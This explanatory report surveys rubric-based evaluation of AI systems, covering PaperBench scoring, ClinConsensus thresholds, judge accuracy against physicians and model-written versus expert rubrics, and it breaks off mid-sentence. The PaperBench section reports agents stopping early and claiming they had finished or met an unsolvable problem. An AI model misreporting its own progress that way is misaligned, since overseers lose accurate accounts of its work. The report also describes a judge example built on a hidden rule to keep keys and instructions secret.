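Two research engineers drafted each PaperBench rubric, and colleagues reviewed it several times. One of the paper's original authors then checked it under a formal agreement, often over multiple rounds. Starace and colleagues approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. Each rubric took several weeks from first reading to final approval and many tens of hours of work. The team also found it hard to train others to write rubrics of the same quality.

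Published papers often leave out settings that someone else would need to replicate the work, so the authors' clarifications went into an addendum that the agents could read. Some papers also have a separate addendum that only the judge sees. These addenda should reduce the number of valid replications that fail because the agent made a reasonable guess that differed from what the author did.

Even the original authors' code would not necessarily get full marks, because the rubric describes a cleaner replication than the one they published. Starace and colleagues found that this code was often incomplete or contained bugs, and it lacked the script that PaperBench requires.

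Medical rubrics are shorter but also expensive to build. The physicians who built ClinConsensus spent about 8 to 16 hours on each case and its 30 criteria, and others spent 2 to 4 hours reviewing it. Zheng and colleagues estimate that building all 2,500 cases cost about 1.6 million yuan.

An expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at a PaperBench paper. OpenAI's o3-mini graded one for about $66, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of human graders. Rubrics of this size would be impractical for routine testing without a language model as judge.

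### PaperBench scores since 2025

In PaperBench's main experiment, published in April 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and four other models scored below 10%. Most models tended to stop early, reporting that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. Starace and colleagues then removed the option to stop and told the models to work one step at a time. This raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%. The original ranking therefore reflected the agents' instructions as well as their ability to replicate research.

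For comparison, eight people who had or were working towards PhDs in machine learning tried a few of the papers. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 got 26.6%. Taking the best attempt favors the humans, who could also use AI assistants, while the agent worked alone. The agent was ahead in the first hours but made little progress after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

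These scores are now out of date. By December 2025, OpenAI was testing models without web browsing on a subset of ten papers with small data files. GPT-5.2 scored one percentage point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on that subset, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2. Later that month, GPT-5.2-Codex set a new high among OpenAI's models, according to the company's safety documentation for that model. Because the subset and conditions differ from those at launch, these results are not directly comparable with the original 21.0% or 41.4%.

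*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) reports more recent figures from a related test with 93 tasks across several sciences. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average rubric score, 59.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 58.2%. The average across the models tested was 49.3%. Mean scores varied widely by field, from 34% for radio-frequency filters and related surfaces to 84% for computational materials science.

The same runs look much worse under a stricter rule. *PAPERBENCHX* also reports how often a model scored above 90% on a task's rubric. GPT-6 Astra, the best system, did so on 13 of the 93 tasks, or 14%, and the average across models was 8.6%. A laboratory that wants a head start on a replication might care about the 59% figure, but one that wants to rely on the replication without redoing the work needs the 14% figure.

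### Giving no credit below a threshold

Some tests base their main score on a pass threshold. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* has 50 professional tax assignments, and an attempt passes only if it earns at least 95% of the rubric's points. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of its attempts. A strict rule makes sense for tax work, where a return that is 80% right may still get the client into trouble. But it gives scores of 94% and 0% the same result, so it can't show whether failing systems are getting closer to passing.

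ClinConsensus combines a threshold with partial credit. Each of its 2,500 cases has 30 criteria with equal weight. If a response meets s of them, its credit is

(s − 9) / 21 if s is at least 10, and 0 otherwise.

| Criteria met | Simple share | Credit in ClinConsensus |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| 15 | 50.0% | 28.6% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

The threshold is meant to stop responses from collecting easy points. Under a simple average, polite and cautious responses earn credit even when they leave out the treatment the patient needs. Across 11 models, responses met 60.2% of the general criteria that recur in many cases, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria about the clinical content of the particular case.

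Zheng and colleagues chose ten by having physicians answer 285 of the cases and having other physicians grade the answers. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, which they rounded down. But the median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have received no credit. That makes ten a questionable minimum for an acceptable answer, and Zheng and colleagues are careful not to present it as a safety standard. The counts may be low mostly because busy doctors write short answers and leave obvious things unsaid.

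The best model, GPT-5.2, met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9% under the threshold. The worst, Grok 4.1 Fast, met 39.6% and scored 17.8%. Most of this gap of about 20 points comes from the formula, which subtracts nine criteria even from good responses. If every GPT-5.2 response had met the model's average of 15.63 criteria, all of them would have been well above the threshold of ten, but the score would still have been (15.63 − 9)/21, or about 32%. Zheng and colleagues instead present the gap as evidence that many responses meet scattered criteria without reaching the threshold.

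Counting the responses that fall short is more informative. In 2,608 of the 27,500 combinations of model and case, the response met eight or nine criteria and scored zero. In 160 cases, no model met ten. In one of these, immunotherapy had probably inflamed a cancer patient's lungs. The models met 27.6% of the criteria on average, but that average doesn't show that every model left out the same specialist tests and steps for managing the side effect.

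Case selection also lowers the scores. Before finalising the test, the team had experts grade responses from three strong models and removed cases with combined scores above 50%. This leaves more room for future models to improve, but it means GPT-5.2's score of 33% doesn't measure how often the model would satisfy a physician in ordinary use.

### How weights decide the winner

In the overdose example, response B asks how much the person took but does nothing else that the rubric rewards. It earns 7 of 22 points, the same as response A. Small changes to the rubric can break the tie in favor of either response.

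| Change to the rubric | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 32% |
| Advice to vomit costs 5 points | 45% | 32% |
| Advice to vomit costs 10 points | 23% | 32% |
| Any penalty reduces the score to zero | 0% | 32% |
| No credit for fewer than two positive criteria | 32% | 0% |

The two responses and the judge's verdicts don't change from row to row. Which response ranks higher depends on whether harmful advice cancels out the value of sending the person to a doctor. Sensible physicians could disagree about that, and the rubric reflects the view of whoever set the points.

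Giving every criterion the same weight is also a choice, and it ignores differences in severity. ClinConsensus uses equal weights and has no penalties, so a response that gives dangerous advice can lose no more for failing a safety criterion than for failing to cite a guideline. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave weights and penalties for later work. ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research that Rao and Callison-Burch used to test their software, has weights from 1 for a useful extra to 3 for a core finding. In HealthBench, one criterion can count ten times as much as another.

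The combining rule can change which model wins even when all the criteria have the same weight. Suppose two models each answer two ClinConsensus cases:

| | Criteria met | Average share | ClinConsensus score | Cases with at least ten met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 15 and 15 | 50% | 29% | 100% |
| Model Y | 4 and 25 | 48% | 38% | 50% |

Model X has the higher simple average and the larger share of cases above the threshold. Model Y scores higher under the ClinConsensus formula because its very bad answer can't score below zero, while its very good answer scores a lot. A rule intended to penalize inadequate answers can therefore favor the less consistent model.

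This reversal did not happen with the 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested, which ranked the same under simple averages and threshold scores. Moving the threshold between 6 and 16 criteria made almost no difference, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. Counting only the share of cases with at least ten criteria met changed one of the top three models. Over 2,500 cases, a model that meets more criteria on average also tends to have more good answers, so many reasonable rules agree. The choice of rule matters more for comparing individual responses or two systems with different strengths.

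PaperBench shows how much a score can depend on the kind of criterion. Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version in which the judge grades only the rubric's code-development leaves and nobody runs the code. With the same agent design, o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full one. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.48. The judge marked much of the agent's code as correct, but those marks only weakly predicted what would happen when the code ran.

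Weights near the top of a tree can have a similar effect. In the made-up paper about training methods, an agent that writes all the code but runs none of it gets 100% for the methods and 25% for the comparison. With weights of 1 and 3, its total is 44%. Swapping the weights raises the total to 81%, although the submission still contains no results.

PaperBench's weights are meant to reflect how important each part is to the paper, regardless of difficulty. The original authors are well placed to judge that, but they may value the part they found most interesting over the part other researchers will use. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid". A PaperBench score of 60% therefore means that a submission earned 60% of the credit as two engineers and one author divided it. Another of the paper's authors could have divided it differently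 without either version being wrong.

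## How consistently people and models apply a rubric

Graders often disagree about whether a response meets a criterion, even when they consider the criterion sound. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for patients in Japan. For each case, two physicians who had not worked on it reviewed the criteria, and both approved 93.6% of them. In the same sitting, they marked a model's response against those criteria, and their verdicts matched only 75.6% of the time.

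### Why graders misread sound criteria

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found that leading LLM judges were sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. In some cases they treated a fragment of evidence as full compliance, and in others they added a requirement, such as particular wording, that the criterion did not contain.

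In one example, a coding assistant has hidden instructions not to reveal keys or mention this rule. The criterion is whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing those instructions. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses and explains that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The judge passed the response because the key stayed secret, even though the explanation paraphrased the hidden rule.

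A judge can also reason correctly and then record the opposite verdict. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested a HealthBench criterion that a response meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that a response asked follow-up questions and therefore failed, then marked the criterion as met. The criterion's negative wording probably contributed to the mistake.

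### Ways to measure agreement

Suppose a response truly meets 80 of 100 criteria. A judge passes 85% of the criteria that the response meets and fails 80% of those it doesn't.

| | Judge marks "met" | Judge marks "not met" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly met | 68 | 12 |
| Truly not met | 4 | 16 |

The agreement rate is the share of correct verdicts, here 84%. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are correct, 68 out of 72, or 94%. Recall is the share of truly met criteria that the judge passes, 68 out of 80, or 85%. F1 combines the last two:

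F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.89.

A judge that marked every criterion as met without reading anything would have an agreement rate of 80% and, after rounding, the same F1 of 0.89. Macro F1 distinguishes the two judges by averaging the separate F1 scores for "met" and "not met", which gives 0.78 for the careful judge and 0.44 for the careless one. Balanced accuracy also distinguishes them. It averages the success rates on met and unmet criteria, which gives 82.5% for the careful judge and 50% for the careless one.

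### What wrong verdicts do to a score

If all criteria carry equal points, the formula for a faulty answer key also works here, with θ as the share of criteria that the response truly meets. For the careful judge, the average score is

r = 0.85θ + 0.20(1 − θ) = 0.20 + 0.65θ.

A perfect response scores 85%, and one that meets no criteria scores 20%. A response that deserves 80% scores 72%, and one that deserves 70% scores 65.5%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 6.5 points. The better response still scores higher on average, but researchers need more test cases to be confident of the difference.

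Penalties lower the top score further. In the paracetamol rubric, a perfect reply earns all 22 points and avoids the 8-point penalty for advising the person to vomit. This judge would award 18.7 of the 22 points on average and wrongly apply the penalty one time in five, which lowers the average by another 1.6 points. The perfect reply would average 17.1 out of 22, or 78%.

Pass thresholds are even more sensitive to judge errors. Suppose a rubric has 30 equal criteria and a pass mark of 95%, so a response needs 29. If a judge recognises about 85% of met criteria and its mistakes are independent, a response that meets all 30 passes only about 5% of the time. If the judge recognised 99% of met criteria, that response would pass about 96% of the time.

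In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) measured these success rates for several judges while building a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The judges marked HealthBench criteria that physicians had already marked. The last column applies the formula to Ren's figures, treating the physicians' shared verdicts as correct.

| Judge | Agreement rate | Met criteria passed | Unmet criteria failed | A true 10-point gap becomes |
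|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 4.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 5.2 |

Llama 4 Maverick agreed with the physicians most often, but its scores would understate the difference between two systems more than scores from gpt-oss-120b or GPT-5 would. Those two judges would understate the difference equally, but one would give a perfect response 84% and the other 70%. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even on the same rubric.

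A judge's error rate may also differ between systems, since even physicians agree more on some models' responses than on others'. Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians mark the same responses to ClinConsensus cases. For the three models on which the groups agreed best, their agreement, measured by macro F1, fell below 0.6 in 5% to 7% of cases. For Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, it fell below 0.6 in more than 28%. If a judge's accuracy is similarly uneven, its errors can change how the systems rank, as errors in an answer key can.

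### JudgeEval and the judges since

To choose a judge for PaperBench, Starace and colleagues built a test called JudgeEval. They took partial replications of five papers, some written from scratch and others adapted from the original authors' code, and graded every leaf of the rubrics by hand. They then compared the models' grades with their own.

| Judge | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
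| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the judge because o1 cost over 12 times as much for almost the same accuracy. The judge grades each leaf of the rubric separately and is given the paper, the whole rubric and the ten most relevant files each time, so grading one submission means processing about 50 million tokens (word fragments). They acknowledge that the judge is less accurate than an expert and can give different verdicts on different runs. Five submissions are also a small basis for trusting its grades on 20 papers.

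These figures are from early 2025, and the best model judges have since come close to human graders on clear criteria. Peng and colleagues collected 2,458 human verdicts on research reports and coding-agent transcripts. On the reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, compared with 94.5% for human graders. On the transcripts, which were about seven times as long, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% and human graders reached 90.5%. With judges this accurate, a true 10-point gap in scores would appear as about 9 points on the reports and 8 on the transcripts.

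*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, reports that its judge, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, matched experts on 96.4% of 1,152 verdicts. Those verdicts came from only 12 attempts, so a few unusual spreadsheets could have affected the result.

Newer judges have not shown the same progress on HealthBench. In October 2026, Han and Kim compared the majority verdict of five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, with the majority verdict of physicians. Macro F1 was between 0.62 and 0.69, depending on how they presented the criteria. GPT-4.1, the judge OpenAI chose in 2025, had reached 0.709. The comparison is only approximate, because Han and Kim used a sample of the data and kept the judges' reasoning effort low. The choice of criteria may partly explain why Peng and colleagues saw more progress. They removed ambiguous and subjective criteria before testing, while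 HealthBench contains many criteria on which physicians disagree.

### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria. A case is one response to one conversation, marked against one criterion, and 94% of the cases had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two graders who marked at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. Kappa, a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only about 0.36, on a scale where 0 means graders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree.

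Borgohain and Mariathas then divided up the variance, a measure of how much the verdicts differ from their average.

| Source of the differences | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the verdict | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else about the case | 81.8% |

If some physicians were consistently much stricter than others, the first figure would be large. Removing the votes of seven physicians with outlying grading patterns lowered the dispute rate by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion matters more because some criteria are easier to meet than others. But the criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagree, so replacing a few bad criteria would not remove most disputes.

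The 81.8% includes both disagreement between graders and real differences between responses that meet a criterion and responses that don't. The dispute rate can be used to estimate the size of each. With two graders per case, the variance within cases is half the dispute rate, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 61% of all variance, including the 2.4% from consistent differences in strictness. Subtracting that 2.4% leaves roughly 58 points of the 81.8% as disagreement and 23 as real differences between cases.

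Much of that disagreement may be chance. A physician might mark the same response differently on another day, but no physician in the dataset marked a case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypical cells repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

They did find one cause that test-makers can address. For some of the conversations, a separate panel of physicians had recorded whether there was any uncertainty and, if so, what kind.

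| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases disputed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of physicians disagreeing by 2.55, while true medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. This is probably because physicians fill gaps in different ways. If someone doesn't say how much paracetamol they took, one physician may imagine a dangerous dose and reject a calm reply that another would accept. When the medical evidence is mixed, both can agree that a good response should say so.

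Adding the missing details to the conversations should therefore reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in it. It would also make the test less realistic, because real patients leave things out and a good response has to deal with that.

### What makes verdicts more consistent

Judges are more accurate when they grade each criterion separately, and also when they reason before giving a verdict. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *RUBRICEVAL*, on criteria for how well responses follow instructions. Combining the two methods raised GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy by almost 19 points.

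| | Whole list at once | One criterion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 63.4% | 75.5% |
| Reasoning, then verdict | 70.4% | 82.2% |

The choice of judge also mattered less when judges marked each criterion separately and with reasoning. Three judges' scores for the same set of responses then ranged from 62% to 74%, compared with 55% to 80% when they marked whole lists without reasoning.

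The table probably exaggerates the benefit of separate grading. Pan and colleagues kept only criteria on which four models had disagreed when marking whole lists, which favors cases where marking whole lists works badly. Models also produced the labels treated as correct, although human graders agreed with 85% of a sample.

Peng and colleagues used human labels and found more mixed results. Marking several criteria at once made little difference on research reports, but on coding transcripts, every judge they tested became less accurate with four or five criteria per call, often by more than 10 points. Grading each criterion separately is therefore most useful when the evidence is long and scattered, which is also when it takes the most compute, because the judge has to reread all of it for each criterion.

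More reasoning may not always help. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that when a judge had a rubric, changing its reasoning effort shifted its scores by at most 0.006. But an average can stay the same while individual verdicts change, so this does not contradict the accuracy gains that Pan and colleagues measured.

Changes to the rubric's wording are less predictable. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, left the human graders' rubrics unchanged and edited the versions they gave to two models. These are the correlations (τ) between GPT-4o's ratings and the human ones on two of the tasks:

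| Task | All criteria in one call | Separate calls | Separate calls with context and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice in essays | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Examples helped with the essays, where they answered the same question as the essay being scored. In the other task, the examples came from different instructions with different criteria, and nearly all the improvement came from separating the calls. For Llama 3.1 70B, the other model, adding context and examples lowered agreement on word choice from 0.55 to 0.51. Both models are old, so the direction of these effects is more useful than their size.

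Huynh and colleagues also found that breaking a judgement into criteria did not reliably improve agreement. On the instruction task, GPT-4o's correlation with human graders was 0.54 for a single overall rating, higher than for the separate criteria. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of rating use different scales.

Test-makers can also run a judge several times and take the majority verdict. Peng and colleagues found that three to five votes gave most of the available improvement. Voting corrects only mistakes that vary from run to run. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs, yet in Ren's test the same model matched the physicians' shared verdicts only 79.1% of the time. The two studies used different criteria, but a judge that consistent would gain little from voting, even if many of its verdicts were wrong.

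Using different judges is more promising, because they tend to make different mistakes. The errors of three leading judges in Peng and colleagues' test overlapped by an average of only 16% on reports and 21% on coding transcripts.

Judges can also agree more with each other without becoming more accurate. Han and Kim found the criteria on which their five judges disagreed most and had a model rewrite them more clearly. On news summaries, agreement between the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. When a criterion was ambiguous, the model had no information about which meaning the experts intended, so its rewrite may have led all five judges to the same wrong one.

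### Whether a judge that matches physicians is right

GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 is within the range for physicians compared with one another, which was 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation.

Suppose every criterion has a correct verdict and physicians make independent mistakes at the same rate. If two physicians disagree 22.5% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time. A judge of the same accuracy would agree with a given physician in 77.5% of cases, while a perfect judge would agree in about 87%. Under these assumptions, a judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other is about as accurate as one physician, and a more accurate judge would agree with them more often.

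But physicians who share training and habits also make the same mistakes. A judge that has learned those habits can often agree with them without being accurate, and one that catches what they overlook will seem worse than it is. Ren rejected GPT-5 as a judge partly because it passed nearly 19 percentage points fewer criteria than the physicians did. GPT-5 may have been too strict, or it may have caught real omissions that the physicians missed. *MBABench-2.0* reports that its better judge was the stricter one.

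The result also depends on which human verdict researchers choose for comparison. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, a judge must agree with the majority of experts at least as well as the experts agree with one another on average. The chosen judge's kappa was 0.54, against 0.43 for the experts. But a majority of several experts is usually more reliable than one expert, so it was easier for the judge to reach high agreement. Comparing each expert with the majority of the others also would be fairer.

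Checking the disputed verdicts gives stronger evidence than any of these comparisons. Peng and colleagues had two groups label every criterion, then rechecked the responses to settle the 9.6% on which the groups differed. They could then measure judges and people against the same settled answers. This works when a criterion is about something visible in the response, such as whether a report gives a date. It works less well for HealthBench's many criteria about what a good response should do, because two physicians can both read a response correctly and still want different things from it. For those criteria, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting agreement separately for disputed and undisputed cases, so that a judge doesn't appear mistaken just for agreeing with one of two physicians who disagree.

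## How much of the grading the rubric itself does

To apply a criterion, a judge may need to know a lot about the subject or almost nothing. Suppose a question asks what £1,000 grows to in two years at 5% interest, compounded yearly. A rubric could contain any of these criteria:

| Criterion | What the judge must know |
|---|---|
| States that the total is £1,102.50 | How to compare two amounts |
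| Gives the correct total | How to calculate compound interest |
| Shows the working | What a calculation looks like |

The answer-bearing criterion states the total, so the judge only has to check the response against it. A criterion such as "Gives the correct total" requires the judge to work out the total itself before grading the response. "Shows the working" is a property criterion, and a response with the wrong total can meet it.

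Many tests give the judge a reference answer as well as criteria, which makes it hard to tell what the criteria contribute. One way to find out is to remove parts of what the judge is given and see whether the scores change.

### Taking away the criteria and the answer

Jhen-Ke Lin did this in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (August 2026), with 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six answer sheets in total. Lin added a sheet of official answers and a blank sheet. Each of the six model configurations then marked all eight sheets three times, producing 3,456 verdicts.

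The choice of judge hardly affected the scores. Differences between the models' answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. The rest came from particular judges scoring particular answers differently. The more expensive judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave much the same scores as the cheaper ones.

Lin then took the twelve questions with the most detailed marking criteria and had the judges mark them again with less help. Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that reflects differences between answers instead of disagreement between judges. The last column covers the five questions on which the writers' scores had differed substantially.

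| What the judge received besides the question | Reliability | Average score | Median spread between writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 | Baseline | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +1.6 points | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | +7.4 points | 68% |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to reliability. Removing the official answer as well made the scores higher and less reliable, but the effect depended on the question. The spread between writers stayed at 108% of its original size on a mathematics question and 102% on one civics question. The judges could work out these answers themselves. The spread fell to between 30% and 36% on questions that they could check only against the official answer. A wrong answer to such a question can look as plausible as a right one, and a judge that can't tell them apart gives both good marks.

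More reasoning also began to help once the official answer was removed. GPT-5.6 Luna's marks differed from the original consensus by an average of 14.3 points out of 100 at low effort and 11.4 at high effort. This is consistent with the judge now trying to solve the questions itself.

Lin's experiment supports the claim that criteria add little when the judge already has the official answer. Lin concludes more broadly that the grading depends almost entirely on the official answer, but never tested criteria alone on the nine questions that had one. HealthBench gives its judge criteria without an official answer. If the criteria in Lin's experiment repeated the facts in the official answer, either might have been enough on its own.

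The other three questions were essays for which the examiners publish no official answer. The judges marked these from the criteria alone, so removing the criteria left them with nothing to mark against. That made little difference, because the judges had never given the essays very different scores, even on a 26-level marking scale. The six writers' essays stayed within 4 points of one another under every condition. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell good prose from bad.

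Human graders could have settled that, but the study had none. The judges gave the empty sheet zero every time and the official answers 99% on average, so they recognised the two extremes, but they may not have marked the answers in between as an examiner would. Han and Kim found that judges can come to agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. The sample was also small, with one marking pass over twelve questions, and the best writer averaged 93%, which left little room to distinguish good answers.

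Marking rules seem to matter more in law. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) measured how well three LLM judges agreed on essays from the Thai bar exam. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 with the full materials, 0.57 without the marking rules and 0.47 without the reference answer. Human examiners with the full materials reached only 0.36. Removing the reference answer again lowered the LLM judges' agreement more, but here removing the rules also lowered it considerably, perhaps because a legal essay can earn partial credit in many ways.

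A judge that follows its instructions closely can't make up for a bad rubric. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models agreed on at least 97% of individual checks when they applied the same checklists. After four rounds of unchecked automatic revision had ruined one checklist, it failed in the same way under all three judges.

### The same judges with different rubrics

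If a rubric supplies knowledge that a judge lacks, the judge should do better with an expert's rubric than with one it writes itself. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *RubricBench* (March 2026) on 1,147 pairs of responses to requests about coding, science, safety and other subjects. Each pair came from an existing dataset that labels which response people preferred. The team selected difficult pairs, including many where the worse response was much longer or more neatly formatted. Expert annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the responses.

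The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the response that people preferred. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Most models did about 27 points better as judges when they used human rubrics instead of their own, and Gemini 3 Pro did 22 points better. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the team chose pairs that mislead judges.

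Writing more criteria did not help. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57% no matter how many rubrics it wrote for each request, up to 32. It reached 75.4% with just two randomly chosen human criteria per request.

Two human graders also marked 100 of the pairs. They matched the preferred response 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini itself scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs. The human graders had to follow the rubric they were given, so the 61% shows that a capable grader gets poor results from a poor rubric, not how well the graders would judge on their own.

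One request reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The human rubric requires a response to identify the missing rate, ask for it and avoid calculating from a guess. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic instead, so it favors a response that assumes 3% over one that asks. Any of these judges could work out without a rubric that savings depend on the interest rate, but the human rubric adds a decision about what a response should do when the rate is missing.

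The results by subject fit this explanation. With one method of writing rubrics, Gemini 3 Flash scored 74% with its own rubrics and 86% with human ones on instruction-following pairs, and 25% and 91% on safety pairs. A model can copy specific requirements from a request into a rubric. But whether to refuse a request depends on a policy, and a criterion such as "correctly refuses" gives the judge that decision.

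People supplied both the rubrics and the labels that counted as correct. The 27 points therefore combine two advantages: knowing more about the task and knowing what people of this kind prefer. Someone planning their savings might well prefer an estimate at a clearly stated 3%, and a judge that preferred it too would lose accuracy without getting any fact wrong. Worse, if the annotators and the people who chose the preferred responses shared a mistaken belief, a rubric containing that belief would raise the judge's measured accuracy. The experiment shows that human rubrics predict human preferences much better than model-written ones, but it can't show that they are better where people are wrong.

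### Faults in experts' rubrics

Expert rubrics have faults too. *Rubricon* compared its automatic rubrics with expert ones but left out one benchmark's chemistry tasks because their expert criteria were vague and inconsistent about numerical precision.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list nine kinds of rubric fault in a taxonomy called RIFT. The faults include subjective wording, missing or duplicated criteria, criteria that combine several requirements, criteria that a weak response can satisfy, and badly chosen weights. To test whether such faults can be detected, the team made 720 damaged versions of 60 human-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks. Each version contained one of the eight faults other than bad weights, which the team tested separately.

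They measured each rubric in 17 ways. One measure asks a panel of N experts whether a criterion is essential and calculates

(n − N/2) / (N/2),

where n is the number who say yes. If four of five do, the result is 0.6, and if only one does, it is −0.6. From the changes in all 17 measures, a simple statistical classifier identified the fault 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the task and the rubric and named the fault directly, was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. The comparison favors the classifier, which knew how each measure had changed from the undamaged original. A test-maker usually has no such original.

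Even among the undamaged rubrics, 10 of the 48 that the team could score this way tended to give more weight to criteria that the panel considered less essential. But the panel was GPT-5.5 playing five experts. Since models and people often choose different criteria, some of these mismatches may reflect the model's priorities more than mistakes by the human experts who set the weights.

### How model-written rubrics differ from experts'

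The rubric-writing methods that Zhang and colleagues compared reproduced only 26% to 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria the methods produced did not match any human criterion. Most of the methods had little more than the request as input.

Models write better criteria when they can investigate the task. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, September 2026) tests how well AI agents update the user documentation of software projects. Before grading, GPT-5.6 Sol researches each task, and it can search the internet, install the software and run examples. Models turn the findings into criteria, and a model from another family challenges those criteria. In one saved debate, both sides agreed that a program accepted web addresses as inputs and disagreed only about how important it was for the documentation to say so.

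For 23 tasks, Liu and colleagues compared these rubrics with ones from the projects' maintainers. The maintainers commented on several proposed updates, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted criteria from their comments. The maintainers then edited and approved the drafts without seeing the other rubrics.

| | Matched in the other rubric | Absent | In conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 242 maintainer criteria | 90.9% | 7.0% | 2.1% |
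| 361 model-written criteria | 59.8% | 38.0% | 2.2% |

The models' rubrics covered most of what the maintainers wanted and added much else. Of the 137 criteria the maintainers had not written down, 76 were routine checks that reviewers often leave unstated, such as following the project's formatting conventions. When experts later saw the model-written rubrics, they often agreed with the additions. So a criterion that matches nothing in a human rubric isn't necessarily wrong, although RubricBench calls such criteria hallucinations.

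The two kinds of rubric ranked the proposed updates to a task in the same order 85.0% of the time. That is much closer agreement than RubricBench would suggest, but the comparison favors the models. A model had also drafted the maintainers' criteria, which may have made the two sets more alike, and Zhang and colleagues used a stricter matching rule. The maintainers also disagreed with one another about style and detail, and each task had only one maintainer.

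### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Health rubrics still showed a large gap in October 2026. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, had Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B write rubrics for 105 HealthBench conversations. GPT-5.6 Terra then edited its own responses to meet every criterion in a model-written rubric, changing as little as possible. The team measured the gain on the physicians' rubric as

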